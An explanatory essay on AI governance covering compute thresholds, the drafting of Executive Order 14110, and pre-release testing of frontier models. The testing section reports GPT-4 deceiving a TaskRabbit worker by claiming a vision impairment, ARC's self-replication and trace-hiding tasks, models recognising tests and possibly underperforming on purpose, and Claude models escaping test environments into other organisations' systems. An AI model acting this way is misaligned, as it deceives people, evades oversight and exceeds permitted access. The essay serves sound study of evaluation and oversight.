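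As evidence, she noted that small models often beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed the older Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. This example weakens the case for compute thresholds less than the parameter counts suggest, because Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. By the 6ND formula, Llama took about 7 × 10^23 operations and Falcon about 4 × 10^24. Llama had less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but used about a fifth of its compute. That gap is still large enough to support her main point that compute is an unreliable guide to ability when the models come from different years.

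Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these limits and reply that compute is only a first filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) discusses compute in this role, along with alternatives such as tests of a model's abilities and estimates of its risks. Under such a system, crossing the threshold would lead to closer scrutiny of the model. *Beyond Training* also keeps thresholds to pick out models at the training stage, but denies that they can govern what happens afterwards.

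Using a compute threshold as a first filter works well for harmless models above it, since their developers lose only the time it takes to report and run some tests. It works much less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because it gives nobody a reason to examine them. Shavit partly answered this problem in 2023 by arguing that new abilities, to which society has had the least time to adapt, are likely to appear first in the largest training runs, even if smaller models acquire them later. This supports using compute to give governments early warning. It offers little help once smaller training runs can produce dangerous abilities, and governments would then need rules that apply to smaller models or to how people use them.

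### The perplexity proposal of 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders suggested measuring what a model has learned instead of the compute used to train it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of pretraining loss and proposed that developers use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

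Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss L is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and

perplexity = e^L

If a model always gives the correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Under Pachocki's plan, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each developer would not cross a limit until it had reached a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring its models.

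Measuring perplexity deals with part of the problem of algorithmic progress, because a better training method lowers perplexity even if the compute stays the same. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) quotes an employee of the evaluation group METR, speaking personally, who thought perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason. Thezvi also notes that perplexity misses a lot. OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Most of the improvement had come from later stages of training.

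On 4 December, Jared Kaplan replied with Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, whose scaling laws had helped make the case for compute in 2020, was now Anthropic's chief science officer. He welcomed the disclosure and offered to work on shared measures, but he had three objections to basing a limit on loss.

The most important problem with using loss as the trigger is that it does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 to o3's 149. Kaplan also warned that developers could alter a model's loss by changing how they train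 it or format the test. He also worried that a limit based on loss would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. A training-compute threshold can cover reinforcement learning, provided that the rule counts the operations used in that stage.

Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as capability at the frontier of such models. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considered far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

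Perplexity also lacks some of the administrative advantages that drew regulators to compute. Companies can forecast it from scaling laws but cannot measure it until training is under way. Each company currently measures it on its own private code, so only the trends are comparable between companies. Kaplan wanted to track general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research together. Somebody has to design tests for all of these, and developers and regulators would have to agree on what counts as a worrying result.

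## How the compute reporting rule entered Executive Order 14110

In October 2023 the Biden administration made training compute a trigger for federal reporting. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from developers of very large models and owners of very large computing clusters. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, calls this rule the first real example of a compute threshold. Earlier that year, two witnesses from RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the federal government, had proposed similar rules to the Senate. Senator Ted Cruz later claimed that the order contained everything one of them had recommended.

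### From a suggestion to a number

RAND's president, Jason Matheny, held senior technology posts in Biden's White House until 2022. On 8 March 2023, six days before the release of GPT-4, he gave a Senate committee eight recommendations in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023). He suggested treating the hardware used for AI as critical infrastructure and considering rules for tracking where it went and how it was used. He did not propose a threshold or a legal authority for the tracking.

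In *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), his testimony to a subcommittee on cybersecurity on 19 April, Matheny proposed using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. His examples of "large" were more than 1,000 AI chips for a cluster, 10^27 bit operations for a training run and 100 billion parameters for a model. He was advising the Defense Department, and he said he wanted to keep advanced AI away from "bad actors".

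His colleague Jeff Alstott, who had also worked in the White House, testified to a different subcommittee on 19 September, 41 days before Biden signed the order. *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) suggested that owners report clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips, and that developers guard against the theft of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It described that threshold as several times the number of operations used to train any earlier AI system.

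| | Matheny, April 2023 | Alstott, September 2023 | Section 4.2, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run or model | 10^27 bit operations; 100 billion parameters | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences |
| Computing cluster | 1,000 AI chips | 10,000 advanced AI chips | 10^20 operations per second |
| Main duty on developers | Report | Secure the model and submit to independent assessment | Report |
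| Legal power | Defense Production Act | None named | Defense Production Act |

The order relies on the same legal power and imposes the same basic duty as Matheny's proposal, and it uses the same numerical threshold as Alstott's. It also keeps a parameter count, though in a smaller role. The order applies to "dual-use foundation models", which it defines as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security or public health, for instance by helping amateurs make biological weapons or by evading human control. Because a company could not easily tell in advance whether its next model would fit that definition, the drafters supplied the numerical thresholds to apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions.

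### The thresholds in chips and days

Matheny did not define a bit operation. He probably meant one operation multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits, since the chip export rule of October 2022 combined speed and length in the same way. Developers commonly trained models with 16-bit numbers, and on that reading his threshold comes to

10^27 ÷ 16 ≈ 6 × 10^25 operations

which is somewhat below the order's 10^26. With 8-bit numbers it comes to 1.25 × 10^26, somewhat above. The two thresholds are therefore about the same size.

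The choice of unit still matters, because chips process short numbers faster. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. A developer that switches from 16 bits to 8 can reach 10^26 operations in half the time on the same machines, but will take just as long to reach 10^27 bit operations. Biden's order counted operations regardless of the length of the numbers. That made the rule simpler, but a company could cross the threshold by switching to shorter numbers, with the same chips and training time.

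For clusters, the order's threshold works out at

10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 H100s

at 16 bits. This is ten times Alstott's example and a hundred times Matheny's. With Nvidia's older A100 it would take about 320,000 chips. If one counts 8-bit operations, about 50,000 H100s are enough, and the order did not specify which to count. The company xAI started up a cluster of about 100,000 H100s in Memphis in 2024, which was almost exactly at the threshold by one count and at twice the threshold by the other.

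A cluster at the threshold needs

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds

or about 11.6 days at full speed, to train a model that the developer must report. At 33% efficiency it needs about 35 days. A much smaller cluster could do the same job more slowly: 20,000 H100s would take about six months at that efficiency. The developer would still have to report the model, but the government would have no separate report of the cluster with which to check the developer's account.

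Alstott's two thresholds were more consistent with each other than Matheny's, since 10,000 H100s could reach 10^26 operations within a year. Matheny's cluster threshold was lower, and a thousand H100s would need about two years at full speed, or six years at 33% of full speed, to reach his threshold for a training run. His proposal would therefore have required reports on many clusters that were too small to be practical for a training run of that size.

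The order also set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, which neither man had suggested. That is about a third of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-3. A hundred H100s running at full speed could reach it in about 12 days, so a well-funded university could train a model that large. This part of the rule could therefore cover small developers, despite the usual assurance that compute thresholds don't affect them.

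### Two laws written for other purposes

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to make sure industry could supply the military. Biden's order therefore presents the reports as a way to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence. Government lawyers probably preferred this rationale because it is closer to the law's purpose than Matheny's aim of keeping AI from bad actors.

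The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, objected that Biden had stretched the law beyond its text and history. Presidents had traditionally used it to raise production, build stockpiles or give government orders for physical goods priority, and disclosure about AI models does none of these things. But the Commerce Department had for decades used the law's information-gathering power to survey industries that supply the military. Those surveys usually covered an industry's condition at one time, whereas Biden wanted continuing reports that included even planned models. The objection has more force against that requirement than against collecting information at all. No court settled the matter before President Trump revoked the order.

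The rules for cloud companies rested on a different law. Matheny had wanted the Defense Department's contracts with cloud companies to include know-your-customer rules, which require a provider to verify who its customers are. Those rules would have covered every customer who wanted to train a large model. The drafters instead used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency, so their rules covered only foreign customers. Trump had set a precedent on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, when he signed an order about foreign hackers who rent American servers.

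Under Biden's plan, a cloud company would have had to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a model with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster faster than 10^20 operations per second. Both conditions had to hold, so the company would not have had to report a customer who used a slower cluster for longer. The order only told the Commerce Department to propose these regulations, which it did in January 2024 but had not finished when Biden left office.

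### Did the order contain all six recommendations?

In September 2024 Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" in Alstott's testimony (Cruz 2024). He wrote during a presidential campaign, and his letter portrayed the order as a plan to control speech, but his claim about the six recommendations is easy to check.

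Alstott first wanted owners of large clusters to report them, secure them, and verify the identity of anyone who ran a very large computation on them. The order required the reports but set the size threshold about ten times higher. It set no security standard for clusters and limited the identity checks to foreigners.

He also wanted companies to protect models above 10^26 operations from theft during and after training. The order used the same threshold but only required developers to describe their protections.

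Alstott's third recommendation was by far the most demanding. Independent assessors would examine a frontier model before training, at intervals during it and again before release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches. If they found the model unsafe, its developer could have to stop work on it until it was fixed. He told senators that the government could give a model "a green light or a red light", according to the hearing transcript, the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023). The order required developers to report the results of their own tests but gave officials no power to stop a release. It did tell the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of regulating models that might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, which meant studying the kind of control Alstott had proposed.

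The order contains no real equivalent of his fourth idea, a "safe harbor" for companies and agencies to tell each other about safety problems. The nearest thing is a board to advise on AI in critical infrastructure, including incident response. The order gives a company no legal protection for disclosing a problem to a competitor.

Alstott's last two recommendations were about gene synthesis companies, which make DNA to order. He wanted them to verify their customers and to screen genetic material above a certain length, perhaps 50 base pairs (the units of DNA), for sequences that could cause disease. The order called for a framework to "encourage" both kinds of screening and set no length. But agencies that fund life sciences research were to require their grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework, a requirement that did not apply to buyers using private money.

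Cruz was therefore right about five of the six subjects and wrong about the safe harbour. The order adopted none of the six recommendations in full, if we count what each would have required of companies. Reporting and DNA screening came closest, and the president already had some leverage over both through his power to demand information and his control of research grants. Licensing would have needed an act of Congress, and the prospects for one were poor. At Alstott's hearing, Senator Mitt Romney said he understood about half of what the witnesses recommended, and that neither chamber was going to work out a bill on it.

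### Who wrote the rule

Cruz had better evidence for his claim that RAND helped to write the order. His letter cites a December 2023 Politico report that RAND's senior information scientist and others gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were especially involved in section 4. Alstott had used that job title when he testified. The letter also says that a RAND spokesperson, in their first reply, described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

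In 2025 a RAND spokesperson told Fox News (*Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*) that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, and that RAND researchers had provided technical expertise and analysis at policymakers' request. These accounts can all be true if staff sent text when officials asked for it and Matheny stayed out of the work. They differ mainly over how much the text mattered, and settling that would require the drafts.

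Alstott's testimony is harder to use as evidence of where the rule came from because RAND was advising on the order when he testified. He may have been recommending to senators what he had already read in a draft, or written into one. The testimony and the order share the figure of 10^26, which could have originated in either.

Matheny's April testimony is better evidence. It came six months before the order and combined mandatory reporting on training runs with the same law, which was not an obvious choice for the purpose. But it doesn't show that the idea began at RAND. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny hired Ben Buchanan at the White House and left only in 2022, so he may have taken the idea with him from there.

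The 10^26 threshold is weak evidence of who supplied it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al.) had already given 10^26 as an example of a threshold in July 2023. Anyone who wanted a power of ten that excluded existing models and covered the next generation would have arrived at the same figure, since 10^25 would have covered GPT-4 and 10^27 was about fifty times GPT-4's estimated compute.

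It is not publicly known who chose 10^26 for the order. Buchanan is the obvious person to ask, because he was the White House adviser responsible for coordinating the administration's actions on AI, according to his biography on the Federalist Society's website. His ChinaTalk interview helps explain why the White House cared about compute, and therefore why the threshold is measured in compute, but not why it was set at 10^26.

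One passage of section 4.2 has a clearer source outside RAND, in the voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in July. The passage required developers to hand over test results, which at first concerned biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The commitments list these four subjects in the same order, followed by bias and other harms to society, so the drafters very probably worked from that list.

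### After the order

The Commerce Department began collecting information by survey in early 2024 and proposed a permanent regulation that September. The proposal kept the thresholds of 10^26 operations and 10^20 operations per second, and companies above them would report every quarter. It narrowed the definition of a cluster by raising the minimum speed of the connections between machines from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

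By then the threshold had drawn political criticism. According to ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked on a podcast what would happen if curing cancer took a model of 10^26 operations. The federal rule would have required the developer to report such a model to the Commerce Department. His question applied more to SB 1047, a California bill then awaiting the governor's decision, which would have imposed safety duties on models that passed 10^26 operations and cost at least $100 million to train. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, replied that the threshold deliberately excluded existing models, which developers had already tested for highly hazardous abilities.

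Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, within hours of returning to office, according to O'Brien of the Associated Press. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, directing officials to end the Biden administration's measures for regulating advanced models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The Commerce Department never completed its regulation. xAI released Grok 3 in February, about four weeks after the revocation, so the federal rule had lapsed before the public saw a model clearly above its threshold, although the rule had covered training runs still in progress.

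The European Union attached much heavier duties to a lower compute threshold. Under the AI Act, which legislators adopted in June 2024, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Unless the developer successfully contests this, it must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes the reporting duty as particularly valuable because regulators cannot act on dangers they don't know about. These duties are closer to what Alstott wanted than anything in Biden's order, but the similarity is not evidence that the EU took them from him.

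European officials also count compute more broadly. Estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pretraining run, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains, but the EU includes compute used to generate artificial training data and to improve the model between pretraining and release, for example by fine-tuning. If a developer uses 8 × 10^24 operations for pretraining and 3 × 10^24 for these other activities, the model exceeds 10^25 only by the EU's method. The gap between the two methods has grown as companies have used more compute for reinforcement learning.

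The threshold of 10^26 operations survived in US state law. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 but in September 2025 signed a milder successor, SB 53, which applies to developers of models above that threshold and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law. The act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

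Trump tried to discourage such laws. Axios reported that his December 2025 order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Secretary to identify conflicting ones, including some that compel companies to disclose or report information. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the order threatened the state thresholds but did not remove them.

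On 2 June 2026 Trump signed his own order on frontier models, after what CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* calls a brief flirtation with licensing. Companies can choose to give the government access to a model for 30 days before its release so that officials can look for cybersecurity threats, according to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*. In a statement from his office (2026), the Democratic senator Mark Warner called this a "rehash" of proposals that included Biden's 2023 order. Both presidents did want the government to learn about dangerous models early, but Biden had made reporting compulsory. The new arrangements also involve a classified benchmark from the National Security Agency, which an essay in Lawfare criticised as opaque to the public. Because the test is secret, a developer cannot predict its model's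 score the way it could predict its training compute.

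## Testing models for dangerous abilities before release

Biden's order required developers to report the results of their "red-team" tests. It defined red-teaming as a structured search for an AI system's flaws, such as security vulnerabilities, discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour. Until about 2023, different groups had mostly looked for these flaws separately, using different methods.

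Red-teaming comes from the military. During the Cold War, American planners had officers play the Soviet side in exercises to expose weaknesses in their own plans. Computer security firms later used the term for staff who try to break into a client's systems with permission. AI companies then applied the idea to language models. In 2022 Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic published almost 39,000 attempts by crowdworkers and others to make a model produce harmful text. This method can uncover failures that nobody predicted, but a red team that finds nothing may not have thought of the right attacks.

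Fairness researchers developed audits of algorithms. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Error rates reached almost 35% for darker-skinned women but stayed below 1% for lighter-skinned men, a gap that a single accuracy figure would have hidden. Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others then proposed *model cards*, short documents that accompany a model and describe its intended uses and how well it works for different groups.

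AI safety researchers developed dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could help cause a catastrophe if it or its user tried. Such an ability might never show up in ordinary use, so testers have to deliberately try to bring it out.

OpenAI combined the three practices in the GPT-4 system card, a long safety document it published with the model in March 2023. The document was an expanded model card that covered bias as well as weapons. It also described a test of whether GPT-4 could survive on its own, which OpenAI classed as "expert red teaming".

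### The ARC test of GPT-4

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, ran that test. Its evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became the independent organisation METR. The team wanted to know whether a model could acquire resources and copy itself without human help. METR's early website said that if a harmful AI system could do this and also resist being shut down, it would be hard to put an upper limit on the damage.

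A language model only produces text, so ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that ran the commands it wrote and showed it the results. The model could also reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC investigated whether this system could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust when running on a rented server with a little money and a paid account for a language model. The tasks included tricking a particular person into giving up a password, installing another language model on a new server, hiding its traces, and hiring people online for small jobs.

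In one of these tasks, which became famous, GPT-4 messaged a worker on the site TaskRabbit to get a CAPTCHA solved, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The researchers had told the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

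Overall, ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating by itself in preliminary experiments. But OpenAI had given ARC only early versions of the model and had not let it fine-tune them, meaning train them further for the task, which might have revealed abilities that ordinary prompting missed. OpenAI acknowledged that ARC would need to do its own fine-tuning and test the final version before anyone could reliably judge the model that the public received. OpenAI released GPT-4 anyway, and ARC had no say over the launch.

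Three days later ARC published its own note, *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (METR, 2023), which also covered its tests of Anthropic's Claude. That December, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues described a fuller version of the exercise in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). They gave four agents, each a language model with some tools, 12 tasks related to survival and replication, and the agents completed only the easiest ones.

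Models have improved a lot since then. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, cites later research in which 11 of 32 systems could replicate themselves. But ARC tested for more than this, and a system that can copy itself may still be unable to earn money or avoid a shutdown.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Two months after GPT-4's release, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out how tests for dangerous abilities could guide decisions about AI. The 21 researchers included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and ARC, as well as Jack Clark and Jess Whittlestone, who had proposed government monitoring of AI in 2021. They presented their plan as an extension of existing tests for bias, toxicity and truthfulness. They used "extreme" to mean harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of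 dollars in damage, or comparable political disruption.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" distinguished between a model's capabilities and its propensities. A capability test checks whether the model can do something harmful, such as find and exploit a flaw in a bank's software. A propensity test, which the paper called an alignment evaluation, checks whether the model tends to do harmful things, such as pursue goals nobody gave it or resist being switched off. A model can be very good at hacking but reliably refuse to do it, or be willing to help a criminal but too incompetent to be useful.

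The two kinds of test support different conclusions. If a model cannot carry out an attack even when experts do their best to help it, whether it is inclined to attack hardly matters. If it can, safety depends on its good behaviour, on the developer's safeguards against misuse, or on both. Shevlane and colleagues therefore suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned. They listed nine kinds of dangerous ability: hacking, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-term planning, building AI, self-proliferation and situational awareness.

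Situational awareness includes a model's ability to tell whether it is being trained, tested or used by the public. A model with this ability can behave well during a test and differently afterwards. This is most obviously a problem for propensity tests, but a model could also deliberately fail a capability test.

By 2025 researchers could measure how well models recognise that they are being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the figure for 2026 is probably higher. However, the experiment only asked models to classify transcripts,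 so it didn't establish whether they behave differently when they recognise a test. A tester who sees good behaviour still has to show that the model would have behaved just as well if it had believed the situation was real.

Shevlane and colleagues wanted tests before, during and after training. A developer would test smaller models to predict the dangers of a larger one, repeat the tests at intervals during the training run, and delay or pause the run if the results were worrying enough. They advised companies not to promise investors or customers a release date. They also suggested that regulators could set a minimum time for testing before release, and that in a mature system a risky training run might need approval from an auditor or regulator. Companies soon adopted part of this plan in their responsible scaling policies.

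### The testing clauses in government texts

Governments took up testing models before release in July 2023 and returned to it several times in the next three years. The table shows who was to do the testing under each arrangement and what was to happen if the results were bad.

| Arrangement | Who tests | When | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | The company and outside experts | Before release | Nothing binding |
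| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | The company | No fixed time | The company reports it to the government |
| Bletchley testing agreement, November 2023 | Governments, working with the company | Before release | Nothing binding |
| US AI Safety Institute agreements, August 2024 | The institute | Before and after release | The institute suggests improvements |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Nothing binding |
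| White House accord, September 2026 | An internal team and an outside auditor | During training and use | A committee of the company's board sees that staff fix the problem |

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the July 2023 commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. The companies promised internal and external red-teaming on the four subjects that reappeared in Biden's order, from biological weapons to self-replication, and on harms to society such as bias. They also promised to publish reports on each significant new model's abilities, limitations and effects on fairness, much as the researchers who proposed model cards had wanted. A separate pledge concerned watermarks for AI-generated content.

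Most of these promises covered only models more powerful than any already on the market. The companies also did not say what test result would make them hold a model back.

The mention of self-replication is the best clue to where the testing clause came from. Governments were already worried about biological weapons and hacking, but few people outside AI safety research were testing whether software could pay for its own servers. ARC had published such a test four months earlier, and Shevlane and colleagues had put self-proliferation on their list in May. The item very probably came from this group of researchers. It may have come through OpenAI and Anthropic rather than the papers, since both companies had let ARC test their models and were now agreeing the text with the White House.

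Other groups were recommending tests to officials around the same time. ARC Evals responded to a Commerce Department consultation on holding AI developers accountable. CNAS (2023), a national security think tank, advised the White House science office to consider evaluations around the release of models. CNAS published its advice on 20 July, the day before the White House announced the commitments, so the advice is unlikely to have shaped them.

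The October order required companies to report test results but not to run the tests. Three days later, at Bletchley Park, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that governments would do some of the testing themselves.

Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had been Sunak's representative for the summit, explained the agreement to members of Parliament on 8 November (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). Nine leading developers had agreed to work with the G7 countries, Singapore, South Korea and Australia to test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. The testers would include national security agencies.

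Clifford thought OpenAI had acted responsibly in spending six months testing GPT-4, but he gave two reasons for not leaving testing to companies. The first was that companies lack the secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks needed to test models properly. The second was that OpenAI had been able to take its time because it had no serious competitor, whereas each month of testing its next model would be a month without sales.

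He also described a principle for how much access governments need, which is that they should be able to test a model in every form the public will get. This would have dealt with one of the gaps in ARC's test. A chatbot can be tested as a chatbot, but if customers will be able to fine-tune the model, the testers must be able to as well. If the developer plans to let anyone download the model, the testers need the full model.

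China signed the Bletchley Declaration but was not part of the testing agreement. Clifford denied there had been a dispute. He said the organisers had always planned a session for allies only, because intrusive tests require trust on security matters and Chinese AI companies had no customers outside China. The second reason was no longer true by January 2025, when an app from the Chinese company DeepSeek became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store.

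### A practice without a pass mark

Testing before release was only partly ready in 2023. The text was easy to write, and a voluntary pledge needed no legal authority. A few teams knew how to run the tests. But that September, Jeff Alstott of RAND, who recommended that independent assessors be able to stop an unsafe model, said this kind of assessment was in its infancy. Shevlane and colleagues called the supply of outside auditors "under-developed".

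The biggest gap was the lack of any agreed standard for passing. Clifford could say only that he hoped common standards for calling a model safe would emerge over time. Setting one is harder than it sounds. Suppose a model fails at a dangerous task in all of 20 attempts. If its true success rate were 5%, it would still fail every time with probability

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

so the test could easily miss the danger. A criminal who let the same model try 100 times would almost certainly succeed at least once, since

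1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.99

A usable pass mark therefore has to specify how many attempts the model gets, what tools and expert help it has, and what success rate is acceptable. ARC gave no such figures with its result, so although "ineffective" was a reasonable summary of some preliminary experiments, a regulator could not have enforced it as a standard.

No government had the power to block a release over a test result either, so companies could ignore results they disliked. The compute rule, which needed no pass mark, was much closer to being ready.

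### Early access and outside auditors in 2026

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up in the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release. By the end of the year, the institute and its British counterpart had published joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The Trump administration renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. IFP, a Washington think tank, has since urged Congress to give the center at least $84 million a year.

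Testing became urgent for the White House in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. Officials drafted an order that invited developers to let the government examine new models for 90 days. They postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May over concerns about American competitiveness, and cut the period to 30 days, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft.

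Trump signed the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It is narrow. Its tests cover only hacking abilities, not biological weapons or self-replication. The director of the National Security Agency uses the classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The order sets no period before public release, and it states that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing.

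*OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026) reported that OpenAI said that week it would take part. The company had also published its own plan for a federal law, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examined provision by provision. The plan would require government testing before release but would not let the government block a release.

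On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from the public. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and opened it to everyone only after officials approved in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps made the scheme voluntary "in name only". The centre is a frequent critic of Trump, but it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Two cases in one month are weak evidence of a licensing system, but OpenAI would have taken a considerable risk by refusing the government's request so soon after the action against Anthropic.

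Just Security, a legal website, had argued that courts would quickly stop any attempt to require permits for AI models without a basis in existing law. The administration avoided this problem by adapting an older power, export controls, as Biden's lawyers had done with the Defense Production Act. It had not prepared the other things a testing system needs. PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, as saying that officials had hired none of the necessary experts and were making "almost vibes-based" decisions. Khan had served the rival administration, but the secrecy left outsiders with little evidence to contradict him. Officials completed the framework for early access in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and kept it private. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates of AI regulation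 asked Trump to release it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) pointed out that the public did not know which models it covered.

Meanwhile, the tests themselves had begun to cause harm because developers had not reliably confined models that could hack. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI disclosed similar incidents, and in August Meta became the third major developer to do so, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*.

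These incidents preceded the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of oversight. Each company sets up controls to monitor its models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor checks them independently, and a board committee makes sure that staff fix any problems. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

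The accord goes further than the 2023 commitments in one respect. It asks for an auditor to assess a company's controls, as well as outside experts to test its models. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on in December. They are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company has settled the standards to audit. There is no deadline for finishing an audit.

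Each company will also write its own standards, so a good report on one may not mean the same as a good report on another. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) had proposed addressing this with a common scale of "assurance levels" to show how much an audit can establish. It recommended the lowest level for frontier AI in general and the next one up as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It also called for credible oversight of the auditors and rapid growth in their numbers, since there were still too few to do the work.

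## Responsible scaling policies

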